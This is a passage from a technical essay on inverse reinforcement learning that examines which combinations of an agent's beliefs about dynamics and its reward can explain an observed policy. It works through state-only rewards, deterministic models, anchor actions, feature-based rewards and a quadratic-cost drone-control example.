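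Studies of misspecified dynamics reach similar conclusions for more general rewards. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the observer must specify the transition probabilities exactly to guarantee that the inferred reward has the right optimal policies, although a nearly correct model will presumably give similar ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that the error can be arbitrarily large because rewards can be shifted between possible next states. A state-only reward prevents such shifts, but the error can still be large, since an agent that thinks its choices are nearly always ignored must have a correspondingly strong preference.

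### Do people care only about states?

The best argument for assuming that reward depends only on the state is that many goals are about outcomes. Someone landing a spacecraft wants it on the ground in one piece, and the buttons they pressed hardly matter. A reward that describes the outcome also remains useful when the controls change. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward is state-only, any reward that gives the right policy under all possible dynamics must be state-only too.

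Assuming that reward depends only on the state can also rule out beliefs about the dynamics. The convention of fixing a reference action's reward never does, because it selects one reward for each possible belief. Kang still prefers that convention, partly because it lets the other rewards depend on the action.

However, the reward often depends directly on the action. In Rust's 1987 model of bus maintenance, a manager decides when to replace an engine, and replacement costs money whatever happens to the bus next. Rawat and Rust describe a model of the routes people choose on Google Maps, in which the reward depends on traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. If the states are road junctions, these are features of the road between two junctions, so the reward would have to depend on the move. Even Fu and colleagues found that a state-only reward could make imitation worse. On one simulated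 running task, their algorithm scored 891.9 with a state-only reward and 1,839.8 when the reward could depend on the action.

An observer who wrongly assumes that reward depends only on the state may attribute false beliefs to an agent that just prefers one action. For example, an agent in the two-state world might know how the actions work, not care which state it is in, and choose "stay" 80% of the time in both states because it likes that action. Under true beliefs, a state-only reward can explain its choices in A only if A is more valuable than B, and its choices in B only if B is more valuable than A. Both can't hold, so the observer would have to reject the true beliefs. The observer could conclude instead that the agent wants to be in A and thinks "stay" takes it there from either state.

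Beliefs that the test rules out can become possible again if the reward depends even modestly on the action. One example is the agent, ruled out earlier, that thinks "go" works half the time in B only. It becomes possible if "go" is 0.46 more rewarding than "stay" in both states, which is about a third of the overall difference of 1.39 between the two actions. Since an estimated policy contains errors, the equations will also rarely have an exact solution, even for the agent's real beliefs. Cao and colleagues suggest using the v that comes closest to solving them, which keeps the dependence on actions small without requiring it to be zero. The observer must then decide how much dependence to allow, and this determines which beliefs are ruled out.

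The economists' taste shocks make a strict version of the state-only assumption hard to defend. A state-only reward allows passing tastes for an action but requires the average taste to be the same for every action, so the agent can feel like choosing "go" today but can't have a lasting preference for it.

Whether a reward is state-only also depends on what counts as a state. If the observer includes the agent's previous state and action in its current state, any reward r(s,a) can be given one step later as r(s,a)/γ, which depends only on the expanded state. The agent's choices stay the same, and every belief about where its actions lead fits the policy again. So assuming a state-only reward rules out beliefs only if the observer can also say what the agent doesn't care about, such as how it reached its current state.

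## Do deterministic transitions narrow the possibilities?

Both explanations of the two-state example are deterministic. The agent that wants A and the agent that wants B each expect every action to have one definite result, and they disagree only about what it is. If the world really is deterministic, an observer might assume that the agent's model of it is too. Such a model specifies the state T(s,a) that the agent expects to reach by taking action a in state s. With n states and k actions, there are nk state-action pairs, each with n possible results, so there are nⁿᵏ deterministic models. That is 16 in the two-state example, and about 6 × 10¹³⁹ with 25 states and 4 actions.

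If the reward is unrestricted, all of these models still fit, because the reward formula works for any believed dynamics. Determinism replaces a continuous range of beliefs with a finite list, so the set of consistent pairs has only n dimensions, the same as if the observer knew the beliefs. But the list includes both original stories, and observing the policy can't rule out either.

In a three-state example from Fu and colleagues, two rewards explain the same behaviour but lead to different behaviour when the dynamics change. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and the agent then has to return to S. It gets a reward of 1 for returning from A and −1 for returning from B, so it keeps choosing a. An observer could explain the same behaviour with a reward of 1 for choosing a and −1 for choosing b. If the effects of a and b are then swapped, an agent with the original reward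 switches to b, while an agent with the observer's reward keeps choosing a, which now leads to B.

### The cycle condition

Determinism rules out far more if the reward also depends only on the state. The test from the previous section then says that, for any two actions a and b in a state s,

v(T(s,a)) − v(T(s,b)) = (λ/γ) log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)).

The policy determines the right side of the equation, so each pair of actions fixes the difference in value between two successor states. We can draw this as a graph with one point for each state. For each state s and each pair of actions a and b, we draw an edge from T(s,b) to T(s,a) and label it with the right side. The value v must rise by that amount along the edge.

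A model remains possible exactly when the labels sum to zero around every cycle. This is necessary because a trip around a cycle ends at the value where it began. Conversely, if the labels do sum to zero around every cycle, we can give one state in each connected piece of the graph the value zero and every other state the sum of the labels along any path to it from that first state. The choice of path doesn't matter, because going out along one path and back along another adds up to zero. These values satisfy every equation, so the model remains possible.

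An edge from a state to itself, which appears when the agent thinks two actions lead to the same state, also counts as a cycle. Its label is zero only if the agent chooses the two actions equally often. The observer doesn't need to know λ or γ to apply the test, since λ/γ multiplies every label. The test works as long as γ is positive and the temperature is the same in every state.

In the two-state example, the agent must expect its two actions to have different results in each state. This leaves 4 of the 16 models, each with two edges between A and B:

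| Believed effects of the actions | Number of models | "Stay" 80% in A, "go" 80% in B | "Stay" 80% in A, "go" 70% in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both actions lead to the same place from A, from B or from each | 12 | ruled out | ruled out |
| As named | 1 | survives | ruled out |
| Reversed | 1 | survives | ruled out |
| "Stay" always leads to A, "go" to B | 1 | ruled out | ruled out |
| "Stay" always leads to B, "go" to A | 1 | ruled out | ruled out |

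For the original policy, the choices in A and the choices in B both require the two states to differ in value by 1.54. The last two models fail because, under them, the choices in one state imply that A is better and the choices in the other imply that B is better. If the agent chooses "go" in B only 70% of the time, the choices there require a difference of 0.94, and no deterministic model works because the two states can't differ by both 1.54 and 0.94.

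### Most policies fit no deterministic model

The failure at 70% is typical. With two or more actions, the graph always contains a cycle. Suppose we keep only the edges that compare one reference action with the other k − 1 actions in each state. The labels on the other edges follow from these. This leaves n(k − 1) edges, which is at least n, but a graph with n points and no cycles has at most n − 1 edges.

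For a cycle that uses each of its edges only once, the condition requires certain log odds, some with a minus sign, to add up to zero. Once all but one of these log odds are fixed, only one value of the last satisfies the condition. Since the n(k − 1) log odds in a policy can all vary independently, a policy drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of having that value. The number of models is finite, so the probability that any of them fits the policy is also zero.

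An observer who knows the policy exactly can therefore refute the combination of deterministic beliefs and a state-only reward, even though no policy can refute either assumption alone. To explain the 70%, the observer could drop determinism and suppose the agent thinks "go" gets it out of B only 61% of the time, or keep the true dynamics and suppose the agent finds "go" 0.54 less rewarding than "stay" in B.

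The test is much weaker with a finite record, since estimated frequencies won't satisfy the conditions exactly even if the assumptions are true. The observer has to allow a margin of error, and a great many wrong models might fall inside it. With 25 states and 4 actions, a typical model must satisfy 51 independent cycle conditions. As a rough illustration, if a wrong model had a one in a hundred chance of meeting each condition within the margin, independently of the others, about 6 × 10³⁷ wrong models would pass.

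### What survives when the assumptions are true

Suppose the agent really does have deterministic beliefs and a state-only reward. Renaming the points of the graph doesn't change the sum around any cycle. So for any permutation σ of the states, the model

T̂(s,a) = σ(T(s,a))

survives too, with the value of each state x moved to σ(x). These are the mixing matrices of the previous section that keep the transitions deterministic. If the agent's actions can reach every state, there are n! such models, including the original, or about 1.6 × 10²⁵ with 25 states. If they reach only m of the states, there are n!/(n − m)!.

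A relabelling that swaps just two states, x and y, can change what the agent seems to want. The reward in x rises by v(y) − v(x), the reward in y falls by the same amount, and no other reward changes. For example, someone who keeps walking into the kitchen might want to be in the kitchen, or they might want to be in the study and think that every door to the kitchen leads to the study.

With two actions, the model that swaps their effects everywhere also remains possible, with the sign of v changed, as the previous section showed. In the two-state example, this swap is the same as relabelling the states, so only two models remain instead of four.

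Still more models can remain possible if an edge lies on no cycle, so that removing it would split its piece of the graph in two. With two actions, the observer can reattach such an edge in any position that joins the same two parts. This shifts all the values in one part by a constant and leaves every cycle unchanged.

### Reward-decomposability

If the observer knows the dynamics, the graph also shows when the policy identifies a state-only reward. The edges fix every difference in value within a connected piece but none between pieces, so v has one free constant for each piece, as Kang points out. Changing all these constants by the same amount only adds a constant to the reward, so with c pieces, c − 1 other dimensions of the reward remain unknown.

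Cao and colleagues call an environment reward-decomposable if all its states are linked. For deterministic transitions, this means that the graph has only one piece. They state in Corollary 4 that, if transitions are deterministic, the policy identifies a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when the environment is reward-decomposable.

The corollary also covers random transitions that meet the previous section's condition on linearly independent next-state distributions. The observer can then isolate each possible next state by combining actions with positive and negative weights, which gives the same equations as in a deterministic world.

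Cao and colleagues also describe reward-decomposability in terms of two sets of states, S₀ and S₁. Suppose every move from S₀ leads to S₁, and every move into S₁ comes from S₀. If S₁ doesn't contain every state, the reward isn't identified. For example, let A lead to B or C, B always lead to A, and C always lead to B. The agent has a choice only in A, so the graph links B with C and leaves A on its own. Here S₀ contains only B, and S₁ contains only A. The observer can add any amount c to the reward in B and subtract c/γ from the reward in A. Each time the agent visits B, it gains an extra c and then loses c/γ at the next step, which is worth c after discounting, so the agent can't gain or lose anything from the change by choosing differently.

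Kang warns that deterministic systems with few branches often fail the condition. A system also fails if it has a state that the agent can never enter. That state's reward affects only the total for an agent that starts there, so the agent's choices can't reveal it.

An observer who doesn't know the beliefs can't use reward-decomposability to select the right model. Relabelling the states only renames the points of the graph, so if the true model's graph has one connected piece, so do the graphs of all n! relabelled models.

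### Reversed controls on a grid

With more than two actions, reversing the controls is much easier to detect. Consider a grid where "up", "down", "left" and "right" move the agent by one cell, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. Suppose the agent knows these rules and its reward depends only on its state. Could the observer claim instead that the agent thinks "up" moves it down, "left" moves it right, and so on?

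Write v(up) for the value of the cell that "up" really leads to, and similarly for the other directions. Changing the sign of v makes the comparison between "up" and "down" come out right, and also the one between "left" and "right". But the comparison between "up" and "left" requires −v(down) + v(right) to equal v(up) − v(left), or

v(up) + v(down) = v(left) + v(right)

in every cell. No other choice of values avoids this. If v̂ fits the reversed model, then v̂ + v must be equal in the cells above and below any given cell, and in the cells to its left and right. Beside a wall, one of the two is the cell itself, so the equality spreads from neighbour to neighbour until it covers the grid. That makes v̂ equal to −v plus a constant.

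The observer can check the condition directly from the policy, because log π(a|s) is γ/λ times the value of the next cell, plus an amount that is the same for every action. The reversed model survives only if

π(up|s) π(down|s) = π(left|s) π(right|s)

in every cell. Take a two-by-two grid where the agent's favourite cell is the top left. In the top right cell, it might choose "left" 44% of the time, "up" and "right" 22% each because both leave it where it is, and "down" 11%. The product for "left" and "right" is four times the product for "up" and "down", so the observer can rule out reversed controls. For them to survive, the bottom left cell's mirror image, the bottom right, would have to be worth as much as the favourite cell.

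On a five-by-five grid, the values that meet the condition form a 5-dimensional subspace of the 25-dimensional space of possible values. They are sums of cosine waves that have the same frequency vertically and horizontally, and there are five such waves, including the constant. So the policy almost always rules out full reversal, except when the rewards have an unusual symmetry.

### Limits on where actions can lead

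Under many of the surviving models, the agent has strange beliefs. On a grid, a relabelling usually means that the agent expects to jump to distant cells. The observer could instead assume that the agent knows which cells are one step away and may be wrong only about which action leads to which cell.

This restriction removes every false relabelling of the five-by-five grid. If the agent thinks that moves to cell x end in cell y, then y must be reachable in one step from every cell that can reach x. Only x itself meets this requirement. If x is in the middle of the grid, for instance, no other cell is next to both the cell above x and the cell below x. In the two-state example, however, each state can be reached from both states, so the restriction removes none of the false relabellings.

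| Limit on deterministic beliefs | Models, two-state example | Models, five-by-five grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 6 × 10¹³⁹ |
| Each action leads somewhere really reachable in one step | 16 | 2 × 10⁵⁸ |
| The actions are scrambled in the same way everywhere | 2 | 24 |

All of these models still fit if the reward can depend on the action, including the 24 in the bottom row.

Reddy and colleagues use a version of this restriction that allows uncertainty. They assume the user presses one button while intending the effect of another, so the believed result of each action is a weighted mixture of the real results of all the actions in that state. With 25 states and 4 actions, this assumption reduces the number of free parameters in the beliefs from 2,400 to 300. The assumption also excludes any next state that no action can really produce. But in the two-state example it excludes nothing,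 since mixing the real results of "stay" and "go" can give any probability of reaching A.

The possibilities narrow further if the agent can be wrong about only one action. Suppose the edges between the results of the other actions connect the whole graph. Those edges then fix v up to a constant, so the agent can mistake the remaining action's result only for a state of equal value. The five-by-five grid meets this condition whichever direction the agent is wrong about, so if no two cells have the same value, the observer can rule out every deterministic mistake about that direction.

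With two actions, the one correct action gives no edges by itself, but knowing it can still help. If the agent in the two-state example understands "stay", it can't have the actions reversed, so the only deterministic model left is the true one. The observer can then conclude that the agent prefers A by 1.54.

### Beliefs with only a few parameters

Researchers often describe an agent's beliefs with a few parameters. This makes the beliefs easier to estimate, but even one parameter may be impossible to infer from the policy. Suppose an agent on the grid thinks that, with probability q, it will move in a random direction instead of the one it chose. Larger differences in value make up for this, as they did for the agent that doubted its control in the previous section. Dividing the original values by 1 − q is enough, so for every q below one, some state-only reward makes the policy optimal.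 Unlike the earlier agent, this one never expects to reach a cell that it can't actually reach.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) studies a similar mistake, using simulated people who underestimate how often they will move in an unintended direction. In one of its environments, the true chance is 30%, which corresponds to q = 0.4 if the three other directions are equally likely. In that case, an agent that knows about these slips would behave exactly like one that expects none if the differences between its state values were 1.67 times as large.

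In those simulations, the error in the inferred reward depended less on how wrong the beliefs were than on how much they changed the person's behaviour. If a false belief hardly affects what someone does, assuming their beliefs are true causes little error. But to measure this effect, the observer would need to know what the person would have done with the same reward and true beliefs, which requires knowing the reward.

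Other parameters are easy to identify. In the two-state example, the previous section's test rules out an agent that is wrong only about how often "go" works in B, but allows one that is wrong about how often it works in both states. Each error involves a single parameter, but only the first changes one state's choices relative to the other's.

Even with these restrictions, estimating the reward and beliefs together is difficult. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* allows separate parameters for the agent's beliefs and the real dynamics, but Reddy and colleagues note that its experiments forced the two to be equal. They tested a variant that learned the beliefs and reward together, and it did better than chance but much worse than their own method, which first learns the beliefs from tasks with known rewards. Their method could in principle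 work without known rewards, but they found that this usually made the correct beliefs too hard to learn. For continuous tasks, they represented the beliefs with at most seven parameters.

*Inverse Rational Control* (2018) had more success with an agent foraging for rewards it could only partly observe. The method chose the parameters that made the agent's actions most likely, and these closely matched the ones the agent used. It can also test for the agent's mistakes about how the world is structured, such as a superstition that two independent sources of food are connected, but only if the observer includes the superstition among the candidates. In the two-state example, an observer who considered only different success rates for "go" would always conclude that the agent prefers A, because none of the candidates has the actions reversed.

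## What do known payoffs, features and quadratic costs leave open?

Researchers make assumptions about the reward more often than about the agent's beliefs, and the state-only reward is one of several they use. Economists usually assume they know the reward for one action in every state. Machine learning researchers often build the reward from a short list of features, such as distance or travel time. Control engineers describe it as a quadratic cost for being away from a target. Each of these three assumptions removes unknowns from the reward, but they differ greatly in how much they let researchers infer about the agent's beliefs.

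### One known payoff in every state

Suppose the observer knows the reward for one action in each state, the reference action of the economists, which some machine learning papers call an anchor action. Write aₛ for this action in state s and g(s) for its reward. Applying the reward formula to the anchor action and rearranging gives

v(s) = g(s) − λ log π(aₛ|s) + γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,aₛ) v(s′).

These are n linear equations for the n soft values. Since γ is below one, they have exactly one solution by the usual contraction argument, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* proves for known dynamics. The solution is what the agent would collect by taking the anchor action forever if it also received −λ log π(aₛ|s) at each step. This extra reward is the value of being free to choose another action. It is small when the agent nearly always takes the anchor action and grows as that action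 becomes less likely.

Once the observer has v, the reward formula gives the reward of every other action. As with the earlier conventions, each belief then has exactly one reward, and the observer can't use the policy to rule out any belief. With 25 states and 4 actions, the anchor removes the 25 dimensions that come from v and leaves all 2,400 dimensions of beliefs.

In the two-state example, let "go" have zero reward in both states:

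| Belief | v(A) | v(B) | Reward for "stay" in A | Reward for "stay" in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions work as named | 9.53 | 8.80 | 0.73 | −0.73 |
| Actions do nothing | 16.09 | 2.23 | 1.39 | −1.39 |
| Actions are reversed | 16.09 | 2.23 | 13.86 | −13.86 |

The last two rows have the same soft values because in both cases the agent thinks "go" leaves it where it is. The equations for v involve only the agent's beliefs about the anchor action, so an observer who knows those beliefs knows v, whatever the agent thinks its other actions do. For example, if the agent understands "go" but may be wrong about "stay", the first row gives its soft values. The reward for "stay" in A must then be between 0.73 and 1.39, depending on where the agent thinks "stay" leads. In general, knowing the agent's beliefs about the anchor action fixes every reward to within γ times the spread of v. It therefore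 helps to choose an anchor whose effects the agent is sure to know.

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *Gradients can train reward models*, use the same fact to design an algorithm that fits the observed choices and penalizes violations of the soft Bellman equation only at the anchor action. The penalty uses the recorded next states, so the algorithm doesn't need to estimate the transition probabilities. *Deep PQR* (2020) had already used anchor actions in inverse reinforcement learning, with one method for known transitions and another for unknown ones. As Rawat and Rust point out, methods that never specify the transition probabilities still assume rational expectations. They replace the agent's beliefs with what actually happened.

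### Is the anchor a convention or a fact?

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* calls the anchor a normalization and not a restriction. Kang and colleagues go further and say that the observer can choose both the anchor action and its reward arbitrarily, because the policy stays the same. That is correct as long as the observer only wants to reproduce the policy, but Rawat and Rust warn that predictions for a new environment may fail if the anchor is wrong.

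For example, suppose the agent really gets 1.54 for each step in A and nothing in B, and knows how its actions work. An observer who gets the agent's beliefs right but assumes that "go" has zero reward will infer the rewards in the first row of the table. Now someone swaps the effects of the two actions and tells the agent. The observer predicts that the agent will choose "stay" in A 52% of the time, but it will do so only 20% of the time, because "go" is now the action that keeps it there.

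The mistake matters here because the true reward for "go" is 1.54 in A and 0 in B. If the observer were wrong about the anchor by the same amount in every state, the inferred rewards would all be off by one constant and the predictions would still be right. So the observer only needs to know how the anchor's reward varies from state to state. In the standard model of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the observer can look up the price of an engine. Most agents have no action with a price that an observer can look up.

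### An option to leave

Some decisions include an option whose payoff is natural to fix in advance. *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content* (Lee, Sudhir and Wang, 2026) studies people who consume fiction or television in episodes and repeatedly decide whether to continue or quit. As Rawat and Rust explain, the model assumes that quitting gives zero reward and leads to a permanent state with zero value.

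This makes the equations for v trivial. The Q of quitting is zero, so the softmax rule gives

v(s) = −λ log π(quit|s).

If readers regard quitting as final, the observer can calculate the soft value of every episode from how often they quit there, without knowing what they believe about the story. If they expect to come back next month, quitting is worth more than zero, and every episode is worth more than the observer calculated.

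The reward for reading an episode is harder to find, because it depends on what the reader expects to come after it. If a reader continues 90% of the time at some point in a story, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the value of reading on must exceed that of quitting by log 9, or 2.20. If they expect the next point to be one where they would continue 95% of the time, that point is worth log 20 (3.00), or 2.70 after discounting, so the episode's reward must be −0.50. If they expect to continue only half the time at the next point, it is worth 0.62 after discounting, and the episode's reward is 1.57. The same behavior could therefore come from a reader enduring a dull chapter for the sake of the next one, or from one enjoying a good chapter and expecting little from the rest.

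Rawat and Rust acknowledge that beliefs about the next episode are central to this decision and that it isn't clear how to specify or estimate them. The method avoids the problem by using the episodes that actually came next. This is reasonable when readers know the genre well, but less so when the story takes an unexpected turn.

The assumption affects what a publisher should do. Lee and colleagues conclude that a platform should charge for its most engaging episodes and leave the weaker ones free, so that readers get through them. But if readers quit at a weak episode because they wrongly expect the rest to be weak too, a preview of later episodes might keep them just as well. According to Rawat and Rust, though, the model accurately predicted from a control group how a treatment group would change its behaviour in a field experiment. This is some evidence for the assumed beliefs as well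 as the inferred rewards, because the response to an intervention usually depends on both.

### Rewards built from features

A reward can also be a weighted sum of d features that the observer knows how to measure:

r(s,a) = θ₁φ₁(s,a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s,a).

The features φ might be a road's length, steepness and traffic, and the weights θ measure how much the agent cares about each. The observer knows the features but not the weights.

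One test covers every reward of this kind. Let Φ be the table with a row for each state-action pair and a column for each feature. For each action a, take the matrix I − γP̂ₐ, where P̂ₐ contains the believed transition probabilities for that action, and stack these k matrices on top of each other to form B. The reward formula for all states and actions at once is then

Φθ = λ log π + Bv.

The observer can choose any weights θ and any values v. So the dynamics survive if and only if λ log π is a weighted sum of the columns of Φ and the columns of B. Multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't affect whether it is such a sum, so the observer can ignore λ. The vector log π has nk entries, and the columns together span a space whose dimension is the rank of the combined matrix [Φ B]. The number of independent restrictions is therefore

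nk − rank [Φ B].

The columns of B always contribute n to the rank, because each I − γP̂ₐ is invertible. The contribution of Φ depends on the class of rewards:

| Class of rewards | Typical rank of [Φ B] | Restrictions, two-state example | Restrictions, 25 states and 4 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reward | nk | 0 | 0 |
| Anchor action known | nk | 0 | 0 |
| State-only | 2n − 1 | 1 | 51 |
| Five features, none constant | n + 5 | – | 70 |
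| Five features, one constant | n + 4 | – | 71 |

For unrestricted rewards, Φ is the identity matrix and spans everything. For a state-only reward, Φ has n columns, one for each state. These share one direction with B, since both can produce a constant, so Φ and B together have rank 2n − 1, which gives the restrictions counted earlier. When the payoffs of an anchor action are known, the observer subtracts them from both sides. Φ then has one column for each of the other n(k − 1) rewards, and B covers the n rows for the anchor, so no restriction remains.

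The case with five features is typical of much applied work. With 100 state-action pairs, B contributes 25 to the rank and the features contribute 5, which leaves 70 restrictions. If one feature is a constant, such as a fixed cost per step, it adds nothing to the rank that B doesn't already provide, so 71 restrictions remain.

We can check the figure of 70 with a method that Rawat and Rust trace to Hotz and Miller. We pick some believed dynamics and suppose the agent will follow its observed policy from the next step on. The observer can then calculate how much of each feature, and how large an entropy bonus, the agent expects to accumulate after each action. Each difference in Q is a weighted sum of the differences in these feature totals, plus a known difference in the bonus. The policy gives 75 differences in Q, and there are 5 weights to fit them, which leaves 70 conditions.

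Five features leave 2,330 of the 2,400 dimensions of beliefs, compared with 2,349 for an arbitrary state-only reward. Reducing the reward from 25 free numbers to 5 therefore removes only 19 more dimensions. Each remaining belief typically goes with one set of weights, so there are as many explanations of the agent's priorities as there are remaining beliefs.

The policy alone also can't rule out the list of features, provided at least one feature depends only on the state and isn't constant. Giving this feature a large enough weight makes some states much more valuable than others, and the earlier construction for state-only rewards then supplies beliefs that fit the policy.

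### Which features to include

One extra feature can matter more than the total number of features. In the two-state example, if the only feature is being in A, the reward is equivalent to a state-only reward and there is one restriction. Adding a feature for choosing "go" raises the rank to 4 for typical beliefs, which removes the restriction. This is why a small preference for "go" was enough to make the observed policy optimal for the agent that thinks "go" works half the time in B only.

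The word "typical" is needed because B contains the beliefs being tested. If the agent thinks its actions do nothing, the rank is still 3, yet the policy rules this belief out. The two actions would then differ only in the second feature, so "go" would have to be 1.39 worse than "stay" in A and 1.39 better in B.

Rawat and Rust describe a common way to identify a reward when the beliefs are known, which is to use a formula with fewer than n(k − 1) parameters (n(k − 1) is 75 in the larger example). But a small number of parameters isn't enough. Suppose the only feature on the earlier checkerboard, where every move changes the colour of the agent's square, is standing on a white square. The reward then has one weight, but the observer can't infer it from the agent's choices because B can produce the feature, apart from a constant. To identify the weights, the observer needs every feature other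 than a constant to add to the rank.

At the other extreme, a reward flexible enough to assign any number to any action in any state removes the restrictions. The Google Maps model that Rawat and Rust describe has 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips. A large neural network may predict routes better than five features would, but the observer loses one way to notice that travellers are wrong about the roads.

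Even when the restrictions are in place, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a common method of fitting the weights, can hide the fact that the restrictions have failed. It looks for the most random policy that has the same expected discounted total of each feature as the demonstrations. Suppose the agent chooses "stay" 80% of the time in A and "go" 70% of the time in B, so it spends 78% of its time in A, and suppose the record also begins in A 78% of the time. If the observer assumes true beliefs and the only feature is being in A, the fitted agent chooses "stay" in A and "go" in B 78% of the time each. It matches the time spent in A but gets both choice probabilities wrong. The observer would discover the problem only by comparing the fitted choice probabilities with the observed ones.

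### Steering toward a target

In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked when an observed control rule is optimal for some quadratic cost, and whether the cost can be inferred from the rule. According to Rawat and Rust, this began the field of inverse optimal control, which later researchers applied to arm movements and other biological behaviour. Cao and colleagues solve a one-dimensional version with an entropy bonus. Its states and actions are real numbers, so counting dimensions is less useful than before, but the algebra is simple enough to show exactly which beliefs remain possible.

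Imagine a pilot keeping a drone near a mark. The state s is the drone's height above the mark, and the action a is an upward push, negative if the pilot pushes down. The pilot believes that the next height will be

s′ = μₛs + μₐa + noise,

where the noise has mean zero and constant variance. The number μₛ describes what happens without any push, and is 1 if the drone stays where it is. The number μₐ is the believed effect of a push of size one. The observer sees that the pilot's pushes have a normal distribution with mean k₁s and variance λk₃. (These symbols follow Cao and colleagues and have nothing to do with k, the number of actions.) If k₁ is −0.5, a pilot who is one metre too high pushes down by half a unit on average.

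Taking the logarithm of the normal density gives

λ log π(a|s) = −(a − k₁s)²/(2k₃) + a constant.

This reward is quadratic, and as before it makes the policy optimal whatever the pilot believes about the controls, because the pilot likes to push by k₁s. So if the observer allows any quadratic reward, the policy is consistent with every value of μₛ and μₐ.

Cao and colleagues find all the quadratic rewards that fit given dynamics. A quadratic in s and a has six coefficients and the policy determines three numbers, which leaves three free. These are the coefficients of the quadratic soft value v. (In their printed formula for the part of the reward that is linear in s, γμₛ + 1 should be γμₛ − 1, but the quadratic terms are correct.)

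The reward λ log π works for every belief because multiplying it out gives a term in s times a. This cross term lets the pilot enjoy pushing down when the drone is high, regardless of where the push takes it. Engineers usually leave it out and assume a cost for being away from the target and another for effort:

r(s,a) = −qs² − ca², with q and c both positive.

### What the two costs rule out

With these costs, the pilot's soft value has the form v(s) = −ps² plus a constant, where p is positive because a drone farther from the mark has higher costs ahead of it. The average push minimises the cost of effort plus the discounted future cost,

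ca² + γp(μₛs + μₐa)².

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

k₁ = −γpμₛμₐ/(c + γpμₐ²).

Multiply both sides by μₐ/μₛ and call the result ρ:

ρ = k₁μₐ/μₛ = −γpμₐ²/(c + γpμₐ²).

The denominator is the numerator's size plus c, so ρ must lie strictly between −1 and 0. The pilot expects the average push to change the next height from μₛs to μₛ(1 + ρ)s, and so always expects to remove part of the error. Because effort is penalized, a pilot would never intend to overshoot the mark or push the drone farther from it.

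There is a second condition, because the cost of being away from the mark must also be positive. Substituting the best push into the Bellman equation gives p = q + γpμₛ²(1 + ρ), and therefore

q = p[1 − γμₛ²(1 + ρ)].

So γμₛ²(1 + ρ) must be less than one. The total cost p includes future costs, which alone would exceed p if the pilot expected errors to grow fast enough.

Conversely, any belief that meets both conditions remains possible. The variance of the pushes gives c + γpμₐ² = 1/(2k₃), and ρ determines how this total divides between c and γpμₐ². That fixes c and p, and the last equation fixes q, so each of these beliefs has exactly one pair of costs.

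For k₁ = −0.5 and μₛ = 1, ρ is −μₐ/2. The first condition requires μₐ to be between 0 and 2, and the second then holds because γ is below one. So the observer can rule out a pilot who believes the controls are reversed. That was impossible in the two-state example with a state-only reward, because the observer could reverse the agent's preference along with its beliefs. Assuming that q is positive prevents this by fixing which way the pilot wants to go.

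An observer who only matched coefficients could miss this. With γ = 0.9 and reversed controls, μₐ = −1, the equations have a solution with positive q and c but negative p. A negative p would mean that a drone farther from the mark has lower costs ahead of it, which is impossible if both costs are positive. A pilot with this belief would expect the error to grow by half at every step, and the expected discounted cost would be infinite. By the contraction argument, any v that solves the Bellman equation for finitely many states is the real soft value. The argument doesn't apply here because heights and costs have no upper limit, so the observer has to check the sign of p separately.

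The limits on μₐ also put limits on predictions. Suppose the true value of μₐ is 1 and the pilot is right that μₛ = 1. The table shows what different pilots would do after learning the true value, with γ = 0.9:

| Believed μₐ | Share of the error the pilot expects to remove | q divided by c | k₁ before correction | k₁ after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.85 | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.48 | −0.50 | −0.46 |
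| 1 | 50% | 0.61 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1.5 | 75% | 1.15 | −0.50 | −0.61 |
| 1.9 | 95% | 5.58 | −0.50 | −0.85 |

A pilot must care a lot about the error to push at all if they think the controls are very weak, or to correct nearly all of it if they think the controls are very strong. In both cases, the pilot will push harder once they know the controls' true strength. Across all the surviving values of μₐ, the new k₁ lies between −0.46 and −1, so the observer can be sure that the pilot will remove at least 46% of the error at each step. For the two-state agent with an unrestricted reward, the corresponding prediction ranged from 0% to 100%.

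These results use only k₁, apart from the overall scale of the costs, which comes from the variance. They therefore also apply to a pilot whose pushes have no randomness, as in Kalman's original question.

### Other beliefs about the drone

If there is no effort cost, c is zero and ρ is −1, so the pilot expects every average push to bring the drone back to the mark. The reward then depends only on the state. For this case, Cao and colleagues prove that, when the noise doesn't depend on the state or the action, a suitable reward exists only if k₁ = −μₛ/μₐ, and that this reward is then unique up to a constant. For k₁ = −0.5 and μₛ = 1, the only belief that fits is μₐ = 2. Allowing any positive effort cost, however small, replaces this single value with the range from 0 to 2.

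The second condition matters if the pilot thinks the drone is unstable. If μₛ is 1.5, the error grows by half at each step without a push. With γ = 0.9 and k₁ = −0.5 as before, the first condition alone would allow any μₐ between 0 and 3, but the second raises the lower limit to 1.52. A pilot who believed the drone was unstable and the controls were weak would push harder than k₁ = −0.5.

Beliefs about noise can narrow the range too. Cao and colleagues allow the noise to grow with the action. Suppose the pilot thinks a push of size a adds noise with standard deviation σₐ|a|, and that there is no other noise. With k₁ = −0.5 and μₛ = 1, the cost of effort is positive only if μₐ² + σₐ² < 2μₐ. If σₐ is 0.6, then μₐ must be between 0.2 and 1.8. If σₐ is 1 or more, no value of μₐ makes the cost positive, because a pilot who thought pushing was that unreliable would push less.

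The observer learns much less if the location of the target is also unknown. Suppose the pilot believes that an updraft lifts the drone by one metre per step, when in reality there is none, and that μₛ and μₐ are both 1. The cost of being away from the target is now −q(s − s*)², where s* is the height the pilot wants. Repeating the derivation for the policy with k₁ = −0.5 and no constant push gives

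s* = 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 1.82.

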